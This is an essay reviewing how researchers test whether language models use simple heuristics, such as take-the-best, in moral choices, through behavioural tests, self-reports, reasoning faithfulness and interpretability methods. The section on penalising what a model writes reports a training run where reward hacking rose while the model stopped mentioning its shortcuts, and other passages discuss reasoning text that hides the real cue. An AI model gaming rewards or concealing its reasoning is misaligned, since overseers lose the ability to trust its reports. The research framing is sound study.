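A rule such as "help anyone who needs it" ignores how much the helper gives up, so a natural test is to make the helper give up more. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) did this in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, with agents that used no language and learned by trial and error in a simulated orchard. A tall agent could pick and eat any fruit. A short agent could digest only yellow fruit and often needed the tall one to fetch it. The researchers then placed a desert between the yellow and red fruit. The wider the desert, the more eating time the tall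 agent lost by helping.

They trained three tall agents to care to different degrees about being better off than their partner. The reward for each was

r′ = r − β · max(R_tall − R_short, 0)

where *r* is the reward from eating, *R* is a running total that gives recent rewards more weight, and *β* sets how much an advantage over the short agent counts against the tall one. The agent with *β* = 0.75 kept helping most as the desert widened. The agent with 0.5 helped less, and the agent with 0.25 stopped helping once there was a cost.

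Helping declined with distance, which counts against a rule that ignores effort altogether. But the experiment doesn't show that the most helpful agent had a moral motive. It might have been slow to respond to any added effort, as an agent acting from habit would be. Mao and colleagues point out that, to rule this out, one would also have to make a morally neutral act take more effort and see whether the agent gave it up sooner. They had not run that test, and they doubted that their agents would behave any differently if the short agent were absent. The test would suit language model agents well, because an experimenter could add the same number of steps to a helpful act and a neutral one.

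### Changing the moral context

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed the moral details of a situation but kept the available actions the same. They started with 302 dilemmas where a person could break a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. One change spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with family or friends. They asked each question in three forms and two orders to cancel biases from wording. This precaution is necessary because Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" can change a model's answers.

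Nearly all 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. This rules out a strict policy of obeying the moral rule and ignoring everything else. Models that were stricter at the start shifted about as much as the others. Turning on reasoning made little difference, unlike in the economic games.

The first kind of change is the most informative about heuristics because it was meant to make the consequences explicit without altering them. An agent that had already weighed all the consequences should have responded the same way, but this change had the largest average effect on the models. They may give extra weight to whatever the text emphasizes, or treat the added sentence as a hint about the expected answer. In a survey of 132 people, closeness to the victims had the largest effect (12 percentage points) and the explicit benefits had the smallest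 (8).

### Paying to look things up

In all of these moral tests, the model received the whole description at once. Researchers can observe how it searches for information by hiding the cues, as Mouselab does with boxes, and charging a fee to reveal each one. *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (2024) describes a version for people, who plan a spider's route through a maze and pay a fee for each location they inspect.

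In the kidney case, an agent could request any of the six facts about the two patients for a fee and choose a patient at any time. As with the boxes, an agent using take-the-best should stop requesting facts once it finds a difference between the patients. The advantage of this design is that a fact the agent hasn't seen can't have influenced its choice, unless the agent guessed it.

Stopping early still wouldn't prove that the agent uses take-the-best. An agent that weights the cues 4, 2 and 1 also has no reason to pay for more once it knows the ages differ. Showing exact ages only a year apart would distinguish the two, because an agent that gives little weight to a single year should keep looking. Varying the fee would also help, since an agent that stops only when information is expensive may be saving money rather than following a fixed stopping rule.

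In Cherep and colleagues' experiment, agents chose between baskets of prizes whose contents were hidden. Each prize was worth a known number of points, but an agent lost 2 points for each cell it uncovered to see how many of a prize a basket held. In the trials without a default, GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose without uncovering any cells. GPT-4o Mini uncovered so many that it earned 143 points, less than the 150 expected from choosing at random. It often opened cells in multiples of five, which suggests that it was uncovering whole rows or columns. Most of the other models opened roughly as many cells as people did, though they may have searched in different ways.

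Language model agents seem to have particular trouble stopping. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents searching for answers often continued after judging the results useless. These agents had the information they needed for a stopping rule but didn't act on it. Stating a stopping rule or the price of each search in the instructions only partly solved the problem.

None of these lookup studies concerns moral choice. A moral version would need looking up information to have a meaningful consequence in the situation, such as both patients getting sicker in the meantime. Points may have little influence on a model, and a model may also treat thoroughness as a duty when lives are at stake.

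### Small worlds

Even with hidden cues, these tasks remain what Savage called small worlds. The agent knows which baskets exist, what each prize is worth and the penalty for looking. In the one-off public goods game, it knows every payoff, and it earns the most by keeping its points, whatever the others do. Gigerenzer's account mainly concerns larger worlds, so a model that calculates in a small one might still use a heuristic outside it. For the same reason, low cooperation in a game with known payoffs is weak evidence of how a model would treat colleagues it might or might not work with again.

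The experimenter has to plan the whole situation to be able to say what each rule predicts, but the agent doesn't need to know the plan. For example, an agent could manage a hospital's messages without knowing which facts about the patients are on file or whether another patient will turn up. The agent would then face a large world, while the experimenter would still have a small one and could change one cue at a time. Mao and colleagues took a small step in this direction when they tested their agents with wider deserts than any in training.

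## What models report about their own reasons

Besides changing a situation and recording the choice, an experimenter can ask a model which cues it used. Many models also write reasoning text before they answer, and in the kidney case this text may discuss the patients' ages, drinking and health one by one. A reliable report of either kind would be more direct evidence of how a model chose than any pattern of choices. But in Freedman and Toni's experiment, the cue that a model named as most important matched the one inferred from its choices only 61% of the time.

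A match between a model's stated reason and its choices doesn't prove that the model can report how it decides. Most people would guess that efficacy matters most in choosing a drug, so a model that names efficacy may be repeating common opinion. To test whether a model can describe its own decisions, researchers need preferences that nobody could guess.

### Reporting random weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created such preferences. They made up the tastes of 100 characters, each of whom faces one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differ on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute has a weight drawn at random from −100 to 100. The character picks the option with the higher score,

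score = ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + ω₃x₃ + ω₄x₄ + ω₅x₅

where *x₁* is the option's value on the first attribute, rescaled so that square feet and decibels are comparable, and *ω₁* is the weight of that attribute. This is a weighted additive rule. A negative weight on ceiling height means that Macbeth likes low ceilings, which was as likely as his liking high ones. Common sense about condos is therefore no guide to what Macbeth wants.

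Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, training them further on 50 choices by each character. These examples never mentioned the weights. To see what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices on behalf of each character and estimated the weights behind those choices. The estimates correlated with the original random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

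The researchers next showed the models new pairs of options and had them report how heavily they weighted each attribute, without saying which option they preferred. Each report took place in a separate conversation, so a model couldn't infer the weights from its earlier choices. The researchers averaged ten reports per character and compared the averages with the weights estimated from the model's choices.

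Guessing could still have helped a little, because fine-tuning had not completely replaced the models' ordinary preferences. A guess that people like high ceilings might match what remained of those preferences. The researchers therefore asked the same questions of the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices. Their guesses were almost useless (first row of the table).

| Correlation between reported weights and weights estimated from choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
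|---|---|---|
| Random weights: guesses by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random weights: after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random weights: after further training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native weights: before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native weights: after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The models could evidently report something about their preferences that they had not read anywhere. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54² ≈ 0.29), so any single reported weight might be far off.

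### Training in self-report

To train the models in self-report, the researchers showed them the correct weights for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. Every weight was drawn independently, so a model could not work out Thor's weights from Macbeth's. The models must therefore have learned something general about reporting weights. Part of it may have been how to use the scale, for example that negative weights are common.

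Plunkett and colleagues also tested whether the gain carried over to "native" weights, the ones a model uses without fine-tuning on choices. They introduced 100 new characters and asked, for example, which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. The reports' accuracy rose about as much as it had for the random weights, or slightly more.

This is encouraging because researchers studying moral choice want to know about native weights, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because the weights are no longer random. A model with strong associations about Jean Valjean could use them both to choose a cereal for him and to describe his tastes. Its description would then be accurate even if it had no access to how it made the choice.

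The researchers leave open whether the models introspect. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth as a man who likes low ceilings. An accurate report is useful for studying heuristics whatever its source, but a report that doesn't draw on the decision process is less likely to stay accurate in new kinds of cases.

A more serious limitation for the fast-and-frugal account is that the experiment assumed the weighted additive rule. The characters followed that rule, and the researchers used it to estimate the weights and asked the models for five numbers. A model that decided by only one attribute would still have had to give five numbers. Researchers could instead train some models on choices made by take-the-best and others on choices made by weighing, then ask each model which rule it follows. Planting a known rule is also useful for checking methods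 that measure a model's internal activity. The decisions in this experiment concerned condos, loans and vacations, and no one has yet tried the self-report version with moral choices.

### Reasoning text that leaves out a cue

Plunkett and colleagues asked their models directly about the weights, whereas a model writing out its reasoning isn't asked to list everything that influenced it. Researchers call reasoning text *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

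One way to test this is to plant a hint in the question. If a model changes its answer from A to B when the prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is B, faithful reasoning text would mention that remark. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts a 2023 finding by Miles Turpin and colleagues that models can derive an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then write reasoning that justifies it on other grounds. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues, reports the same problem in models built to reason before answering.

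*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful text on standard test questions without planted hints, though less in models that reason before answering. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasons. In the kidney case, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether patient A should come before patient B, citing A's youth, and "yes" again when asked whether B should come before A, citing B's sobriety. At least one of those explanations leaves out what made the model answer "yes".

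The faithfulness of a model's written reasoning seems to depend on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, according to research reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026). One study in that review found that reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, but it tested only one kind of hint, on one set of exam questions. Measuring faithfulness on exam questions therefore can't replace measuring it on moral choices.

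Tests with hints detect cues that a model used but didn't mention. A model that uses take-the-best may do the opposite and mention cues that it didn't use. If age alone settles who gets the kidney, the model may still write about drinking and health, because people expect a careful answer to cover them. A reader would then think it had weighed all three cues.

Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and the models could still reach the correct answer. In such cases the model didn't need the later sentences, but it could still have used the facts in them, because it had already read those facts in the question. To test whether patients' health affects a model's choice, an experimenter therefore has to change their health in the case description. Deleting a sentence about health from the model's reasoning only tests whether the model needed that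 sentence.

### Penalizing what a model writes

Training can widen the gap between the cues a model uses and the ones it writes about. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) used a small training run, not part of any released model, to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's reasoning text. The report checked for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

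According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of the run, but solutions with the characteristics of reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without direct pressure on the reasoning text, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, so the pressure probably caused the increase in the first run.

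The same thing could happen with a moral cue. Suppose a medical model chooses which of two patients to treat, and a developer penalizes it whenever its reasoning text cites a patient's age. The model might learn to ignore age, or it might learn to cite only health while still choosing based on age. Its text would look the same in both cases. A tester could tell them apart by making the two patients the same age, since the choice would change only if age had mattered.

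### Counting reasoning steps as cues

Another approach uses the length of the reasoning text and ignores its content. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) treats each step of reasoning as one cue, so a model that writes more steps counts as having used more cues. If that were right, we could measure how frugal a model is by counting sentences.

Bogdan starts from a theory of when an agent should stop gathering cues. An agent that is unsure how far to trust its own evidence pays a price for each additional cue, because the cue also makes it more committed to a view of its own reliability that may be wrong. If the agent is unsure enough, it does best to stop after a few good cues. Bogdan proves that this policy chooses exactly as take-the-best does if the cues satisfy

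Lᵢ > Lᵢ₊₁ + Lᵢ₊₂ + …

where *Lᵢ* is the strength of the evidence from the *i*th cue. This is the same non-compensatory condition that weights of 4, 2 and 1 satisfy. Bogdan describes heuristics and this kind of inference as two descriptions of the same computation, but identical choices don't establish an identical computation.

The theory predicts that longer reasoning will hurt on questions where a model can't tell how good its evidence is. Bogdan tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and five smaller models, with 31 questions that had no determinable answer. Twenty were forecasts of one-off events, nine were about invented things, and two were strategic dilemmas. A response to these counted as correct if the model chose "cannot be determined". Another 14 questions, on arithmetic and probability, had definite answers and served as controls. Each model answered every question five times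 under each of five instructions, for 7,875 responses in all.

| Instruction | Correct on questions with no determinable answer |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 77.1% |
| Reason in three steps or fewer | 66.5% |
| Reason in about seven steps | 64.7% |
| Reason in about 15 steps | 64.4% |
| Reason without a limit | 62.1% |

On the control questions, accuracy stayed near 82% whether or not the models reasoned. Bogdan had preregistered the prediction and the analysis, and the result met the criteria. After allowing for differences between models and questions, the estimated drop was 17.3 percentage points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5).

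The effect varied widely between models. It was clear in three Qwen models, while the results for Claude and GPT-4o were in the same direction but inconclusive. Mistral's result was also inconclusive, and reasoning helped the smallest model, Phi-3.5. When Bogdan allowed the effect of reasoning to vary from question to question, the probability that the overall effect was harmful fell to 93.5%, just below the 95% that the main test required.

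The experiment is good evidence that asking some models to reason makes them less willing to say that a question has no answer, but much weaker evidence about the number of cues. Accuracy fell by almost 11 points between no reasoning and very short reasoning, but by only about 2 more between three steps and 15. If each step brought in another unreliable cue, longer reasoning should have lowered accuracy more. A simpler explanation is that a request to reason suggests there is an answer to find. The control questions don't rule this out, because "cannot be determined" was never the right answer to them, so being more willing to commit to an answer would not have lowered accuracy.

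The number of steps the models actually wrote is also a poor measure of how many cues they used. When Bogdan counted steps by sentence, more steps went with better performance on the undecidable questions relative to the controls. Counting by paragraph reversed the relationship, even though the number of cues a model uses can't depend on where its paragraphs end. Bogdan argues that the relationship can mislead because models choose how much to write depending on how an attempt is going. The main test rightly relies on the assigned length instead.

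The kidney case shows why a reasoning step doesn't always correspond to one cue. "Patient A is younger, but B is healthier and drinks less" contains three cues in one sentence. "A is younger. A therefore has more years to gain. So A would benefit more from the kidney" takes three sentences but uses only age. A sentence can also mention a cue that has no effect on the choice. A model that answers directly has still used cues, since it reads the entire case before it writes anything.

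Combining Bogdan's instructions with cue removal would properly test whether longer reasoning brings in more cues. If it does, equalizing the patients' health should change more choices when the model reasons in 15 steps than in three. The same question applies to economic games, where models cooperate less when they reason, and the length of their reasoning doesn't answer it there either. Bogdan's experiment also left out models trained specifically to reason at length and open-ended ethical dilemmas, which would have needed expert graders.

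### Checking a report against the cues

People are fallible reporters too. The highest correlation between reported and actual weights that Plunkett and colleagues found in research on people is about 0.80, from a 2025 study by Adam Morris and colleagues. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson were less favorable to self-report in their well-known 1977 paper. Plunkett and colleagues conclude that models can report their weights about as accurately as people. This is fair for models trained in self-report, but the models did much worse before that training. The comparison also uses the best human result, which came from different tasks.

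Models' reports about their reasons are easier to check than people's. Suppose a model gives the kidney to the 30-year-old rather than the 70-year-old and, in a separate conversation, reports weights of 60 for age, 20 for drinking and 10 for health. If the report is accurate, changing the other two cues will never reverse this choice, because 60 is more than 20 and 10 combined. If both patients are 30, the one who drinks less will get the kidney. If the weights are instead 40, 30 and 30, the 70-year-old will get the kidney when he both drinks less and is healthier. The experimenter can run all of these cases and see which report fits. The model should report its weights in a separate conversation because a model that sees its own explanation may choose to match it.

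The experimenter can also repeat a case with a model far more often than would be useful with a person, and often enough to separate real effects from chance. Suppose a model changes its choice in one of eight repetitions of an identical case. An estimate of that rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 20 repetitions and less than 1 point with 2,000, which is small enough to detect a cue that changes even a few percent of choices.

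Such checks can show that a report names the wrong cue, or that a cue the model claims to have ignored affects its choices. They can't confirm a report about the rule itself, such as that the model looked at age and stopped, because weighting three cues 4, 2 and 1 and adding them up would lead to the same choices.

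## How internal measurements can show which cues a model uses

To find out whether a model based its choice only on a patient's age, researchers have to look at the computation that produced the choice. They can do this with open-weight models, whose developers publish the files.

The statement that a model "uses" a cue such as drinking can mean three things, and each needs different evidence:

- The model *encodes* drinking if its internal numbers reveal which patient drinks more.
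- Drinking *affects the decision margin* if changing it makes the model favor one patient more or less strongly.
- Drinking *decides the choice* if changing it moves the kidney from one patient to the other.

A model can encode a cue that never affects its margin, and a cue can affect the margin without changing the choice. A model that uses take-the-best with age first can still encode drinking, but drinking should have no effect on its decision when the ages differ. Under a weighted additive rule with weights of 4, 2 and 1, drinking always affects the margin but can change the choice only when the ages are equal.

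### Stopping early in a model that reads everything

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word or piece of a word in the prompt, and updates these lists layer by layer. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes the hidden states as a kind of memory that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones. Components called attention heads move information from one word's position to another, and other components transform the information at each position separately.

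Each layer processes all the words of the prompt in parallel, and the number of layers is the same for every prompt. A model therefore processes the words about drinking even when the ages differ, so "the search stops at age" can only be a claim about which cues affect the decision. The order of the layers doesn't show the order of search either, because a model might represent drinking in an early layer and age in a later one, and still decide by age alone.

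### The margin test for two patients

In the original pair, the 30-year-old patient A does worse than the 70-year-old patient B on both drinking and health. An experimenter first gives both patients the same health, then the same drinking habits as well. In the table, *m* is the margin that an age difference produces in a model using take-the-best, assuming the margin reflects only the deciding cue.

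| Version of the case | Margin for A with weights of 4, 2 and 1 | Margin for A under take-the-best | Choice under both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 | *m* | A |
| Same health | 4 − 2 = 2 | *m* | A |
| Same health and same drinking | 4 | *m* | A |

The choice is A in every row, and only the weighted rule's margin changes. If each point of the weighted score again adds 0.5 to the log odds of choosing A, a model that weighs the cues chooses A with probability 62%, then 73%, then 88%.

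A constant margin could also come from a model that ignores drinking and health, so the experimenter needs a second pair in which the patients are the same age. Suppose A and B swap drinking habits in each pair. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the swap moves the margin by 4 points whether or not the ages differ. Under take-the-best, the swap changes nothing when the ages differ, but when they are the same, A gets the kidney instead of B.

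Varying the age gap provides another check. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) points out that take-the-best ignores how much the options differ on the deciding cue. Narrowing the gap from 40 years to 10 should therefore leave the margin unchanged if the model uses take-the-best, but shrink it if the model weighs exact ages.

The margin test can miss a cue that a model uses. A model might add up all three cues and then exaggerate the result, so that any positive total gives A a probability of 99.9%. Its margin would barely move when drinking changed, even though drinking was part of the sum. Detecting this requires measuring the computation before the final step.

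### Reading a cue from hidden states

The simplest internal measurement is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. To test whether the model encodes how much patients drink, a researcher would run it on several hundred pairs of patients, save the hidden states, and train the probe to predict from them which patient drinks more. If the probe succeeds on new pairs, the model encodes this information.

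*Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe's high score shows only that information is available, and it also warns about correlated features. If the older patients in the training cases are usually the sicker ones, a probe trained to detect health may be detecting age instead. The experimenter can prevent this by varying age and health independently.

Models often encode information that they fail to use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which a model had to pick the correct value from about 50 candidates. When the model answered wrongly, a probe could read the correct value from its last layer 74% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

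Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a probe's features by removing them. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used an existing probe that reads truth from the model's hidden states. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden states into thousands of features. They ranked the features once by how closely they lined up with the probe, and once by how sensitive the model's margin between "True" and "False" was to them. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists.

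Removing features that appeared on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The contrast was smaller when the researchers chose features using half of the questions and tested them on the other half (12% against 8.5%). So the features that mattered only to the probe had some effect on the model's answers, but they were a poor guide to what the model relied on.

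In the case of the two patients, a probe could find information about drinking in the model's hidden states whichever of the two rules the model follows. Only an experiment that changes those states can show whether that information affects the model's choice.

### Swapping activity between two cases

*Activation patching*, also called an interchange intervention, copies a model's internal activity from one case into its processing of another. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) calls it the gold-standard causal test for finding which components drive a behavior.

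Suppose a model has a margin of 1 for patient A in the original case and a margin of 3 when both patients drink the same amount. The experimenter runs the second case and saves the output of one attention head. She then runs the original case, but replaces that head's output with the saved one. If the margin rises from 1 to 2, the head carries half the effect of drinking:

recovered share = (2 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.5

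*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this share among the common measures but warns that it becomes erratic when the denominator is close to zero. That is a serious drawback here because, under take-the-best, the two cases have the same margin, so the denominator is zero. The experimenter should report the change in the margin instead.

Patching can also detect a model that passes the margin test even though it doesn't ignore drinking. One component might use drinking in B's favor while another uses it in A's favor, so that the two effects cancel out. The margin would stay constant when the experimenter changed the prompt, but it would move when she patched either component alone.

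A finer version, *path patching*, replaces only what one component passes to another. It could show whether information about drinking reaches the final answer directly or only through the components that compare ages.

Patching every component takes a long time in a large model, so many researchers estimate the effects with a shortcut called attribution patching. It measures how the margin responds to a tiny change in a component's activity and assumes that a large change would have a proportional effect. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network reacts to the change, and very little from the component itself. Such errors are a particular risk with take-the-best, which is defined by an abrupt switch. Drinking has no effect while the ages differ and full effect once they don't, so a tiny change to the age signal may be too small to trigger this switch.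 Zhang and Wang recommend using the shortcut to screen components, then flagging and correcting unreliable estimates. Their correction reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Switching components off

In an *internal ablation*, the experimenter removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its output to zero, and observes what changes. Barez and colleagues distinguish three properties that such experiments can test. A set of components is *necessary* for a behavior if removing it damages the behavior, *sufficient* if it can produce the behavior while the rest of the model is given uninformative activity, and *specific* if removing it leaves other behaviors unchanged. A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behavior. According to Barez and colleagues, the circuits researchers find typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behavior. A circuit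 for comparing ages could explain that much of the variation in a decision even if drinking and health also influenced it.

Ablation can understate a component's importance because other components may compensate for its removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers removed one attention layer, another layer increased its effect and partly compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect in several models and described it as imperfect and noisy. If a model still gives the kidney to the younger patient after an experimenter removes a component that compares ages, the component may have been unimportant, or something else may have compensated for its removal.

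Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation for this apparent repair. They studied true-or-false judgments in four models and found that one or two neurons in each carried more than half of the total effect on the margin. They then weakened the signal in these core neurons by degrees, and measured how much each of 81 later units (neurons or combinations of neurons) contributed to the margin. A straight line described 68 of the 81:

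contribution = own part + γ × dose

The dose is 1 when the core signal is at its natural strength, 0 when it is neutral, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer. γ was negative in 52 of these units, so they already counteracted the core signal in the untouched model. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights.

Suppose a component adds 5 points for the younger patient and a counterweight subtracts a fifth of that amount. The margin from age is then 5 − 1 = 4. Deleting the component removes both its 5 points and the counterweight's 1-point subtraction, so the margin falls by 4. An experimenter who expected a drop of 5 would wrongly conclude that another part of the model had begun supplying the missing point.

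The straight lines also predicted the effects of doses that Ahmad and colleagues had left out when fitting them. The relationship is straight only within the natural range, between −1 and 1, and levels off beyond it. Setting a neuron to zero, or to its average over many prompts, produces a different dose for each prompt, which may help explain why earlier results looked noisy.

Activity outside the natural range can also mislead because it may activate a *dormant pathway*, a route through the network that plays no part in ordinary processing. If an experimenter amplifies the signal for drinking to ten times its normal strength and the model switches to patient B, the switch doesn't show that drinking mattered at normal strength.

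Doses inside the natural range would be useful for separating the two rules, because they can make the choice itself informative. Let λ be the strength of the age signal. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the margin for A in the original pair is

4λ − 2 − 1

which becomes negative when λ falls below 0.75, and the kidney then goes to B. If only drinking favors B, the switch comes at 0.5, and if only health favors B, it comes at 0.25. A model using take-the-best would also switch to B at some point, when the age signal became too weak to register as a difference. But that point would be the same in all three cases, because the other cues have no say until the comparison of ages has failed.

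### Looking for a whole algorithm

Researchers can also write down a complete algorithm, rather than follow one cue, and look for it inside the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) explains the procedure. An *alignment* pairs each variable of the algorithm with part of the network and includes a function that translates that part's activity into values of the variable. The researcher then swaps this activity between cases and checks whether the network's output changes as it would if the network followed the algorithm. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the right output.

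For the weighted additive rule, one variable could be the subtotal for drinking and health, 2*d₂* + *d₃*. For take-the-best, it could be the patient favored by the first of those two cues on which the patients differ. Suppose a part of the network holds the subtotal, and the experimenter replaces it with the subtotal from another case. If the patients are the same age, both algorithms predict that the kidney goes to whichever patient the new subtotal favors. If the ages differ, both predict that the choice stays the same. That part of the network therefore gets an interchange accuracy of 100% under either algorithm.

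Swaps inside the network can't distinguish the two rules if the researcher scores them by the model's choices. Scoring them by margins can, because swapping the subtotal in a pair with different ages should change the margin under one rule but not the other.

The translating function is a weak point too. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated this function can be. They also showed this in practice with a task in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". An algorithm for this task perfectly matched language models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

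A complicated function can evidently carry out the algorithm itself. Most researchers allow only linear functions, which avoids the trivial result but requires them to assume that networks store information in a linear form. A sensible precaution is to look for take-the-best in an untrained copy of the model as well. If the search succeeds there, success in the trained model is not evidence that the model uses take-the-best.

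### Several algorithms in one network

Even with strict limits on the translating function, more than one algorithm can pass. An explanation is *identifiable* if the evidence fits it and no rival explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether the usual tests single out one explanation, using networks small enough to examine every possibility.

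One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each. It learned the function XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Different sequences of logical steps can compute this function. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

Méloux and colleagues searched the network for circuits and found 85 parts that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each part had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. They also started from two candidate algorithms, looked for places where the network might carry them out, and found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each algorithm.

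When the experiment was repeated with many networks of slightly different sizes, fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. Larger networks had more explanations. Networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer, but the number stopped falling beyond about four functions.

Only some of this variety matters for heuristics. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a researcher testing for take-the-best needs to know only which algorithm the network follows. It is more troubling that two different algorithms both passed, even though the researchers could inspect every neuron in the network. A report that a model "contains" take-the-best is therefore weak evidence unless the researcher also looked for the weighted additive rule, with the same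 freedom to choose alignments, and failed to find it.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks may exaggerate the problem, but they think others need to show why it would disappear in larger ones. They found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that recognizes handwritten digits. They also suggest a stricter standard, which would require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

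### Same behavior, different mechanism

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs an extreme case from two networks. One has four units that feed back into one another, and the other is a simple chain in which each unit copies the one before. After two steps, both have the same relation between input and output, so trials that only set the input and read the output at that point cannot tell them apart. Recording one unit in the middle gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units takes about four trials to reach the same odds.

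This pair is artificial, but ordinary training produces differences too. He and colleagues trained 30 small networks to determine whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 were right every time. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of hidden units in each network that carries the answer. A set qualified if swapping its units' values between two strings made the output follow the swap more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, 19 needed three and one needed four.

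They found similar differences in language models on the task with Mary and John. In GPT-2 small, the answer depended on three attention heads. Another group had trained five models with the same architecture from different random starting points, and in each of those the answer depended on two heads. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate.

A larger circuit doesn't necessarily carry more cues. Three heads might all carry a patient's age, while two heads might together carry age, drinking and health. These results show that models that perform equally well may use different mechanisms, so a finding about how one model chooses between patients may not apply to another that makes the same choices.

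### Claims narrow enough to settle

He et al. are more optimistic than Méloux et al. because they test narrower statements instead of trying to identify the full algorithm. One such statement is "some set of at most three heads carries the answer in more than 90% of swaps". They keep running swaps until the chance of wrongly asserting the statement is below 5%.

The researchers tested claims about seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on tasks such as naming a country's capital. Before each test, they registered the claim and predicted how many swaps it would take. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 swaps for each, and 89% of these counts fell within the predicted range.

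Researchers usually measure a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and report whether it exceeds the threshold. This can mislead them when they test many circuits, because one may exceed the threshold by luck. When the best circuit's true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this method still produced a passing result 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

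Showing that no pair of heads is enough takes much more work than showing that some pair is, because a researcher has to rule out every pair in the model instead of finding one that works. This took He and colleagues between 100,000 and 300,000 swaps. They succeeded in all 118 cases of this kind, but it was a lot of work even for models that are small by current standards.

This asymmetry makes take-the-best easier to refute than to confirm. A researcher can refute it by finding one route by which drinking reaches the decision when the ages differ. To confirm it, she has to show that no such route exists, but no finite experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, only that it is smaller than some stated threshold. In He and colleagues' tests, the work needed to test a claim rose with the inverse square of the distance from the threshold, so halving the distance roughly quadrupled the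 work.

A claim about heuristics should therefore be specific enough for an experiment to refute. "The model uses take-the-best" is too broad. A testable claim would be that when the ages differ by at least 20 years, swapping the activity that encodes drinking changes the log odds by less than 0.1 in 95% of pairs. A second would be that drinking does change the log odds when the ages are equal. Together, these claims would cover most of what take-the-best means for a language model.

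### Testing the methods on a known rule

Because each method can fail, researchers need to test it on networks whose rule they already know. Training a network on a rule's choices does not guarantee that it uses that rule, because the training rewards only correct choices, however the network reaches them. The experiment that fine-tuned language models on the choices of invented characters with random attribute weights used this kind of training.

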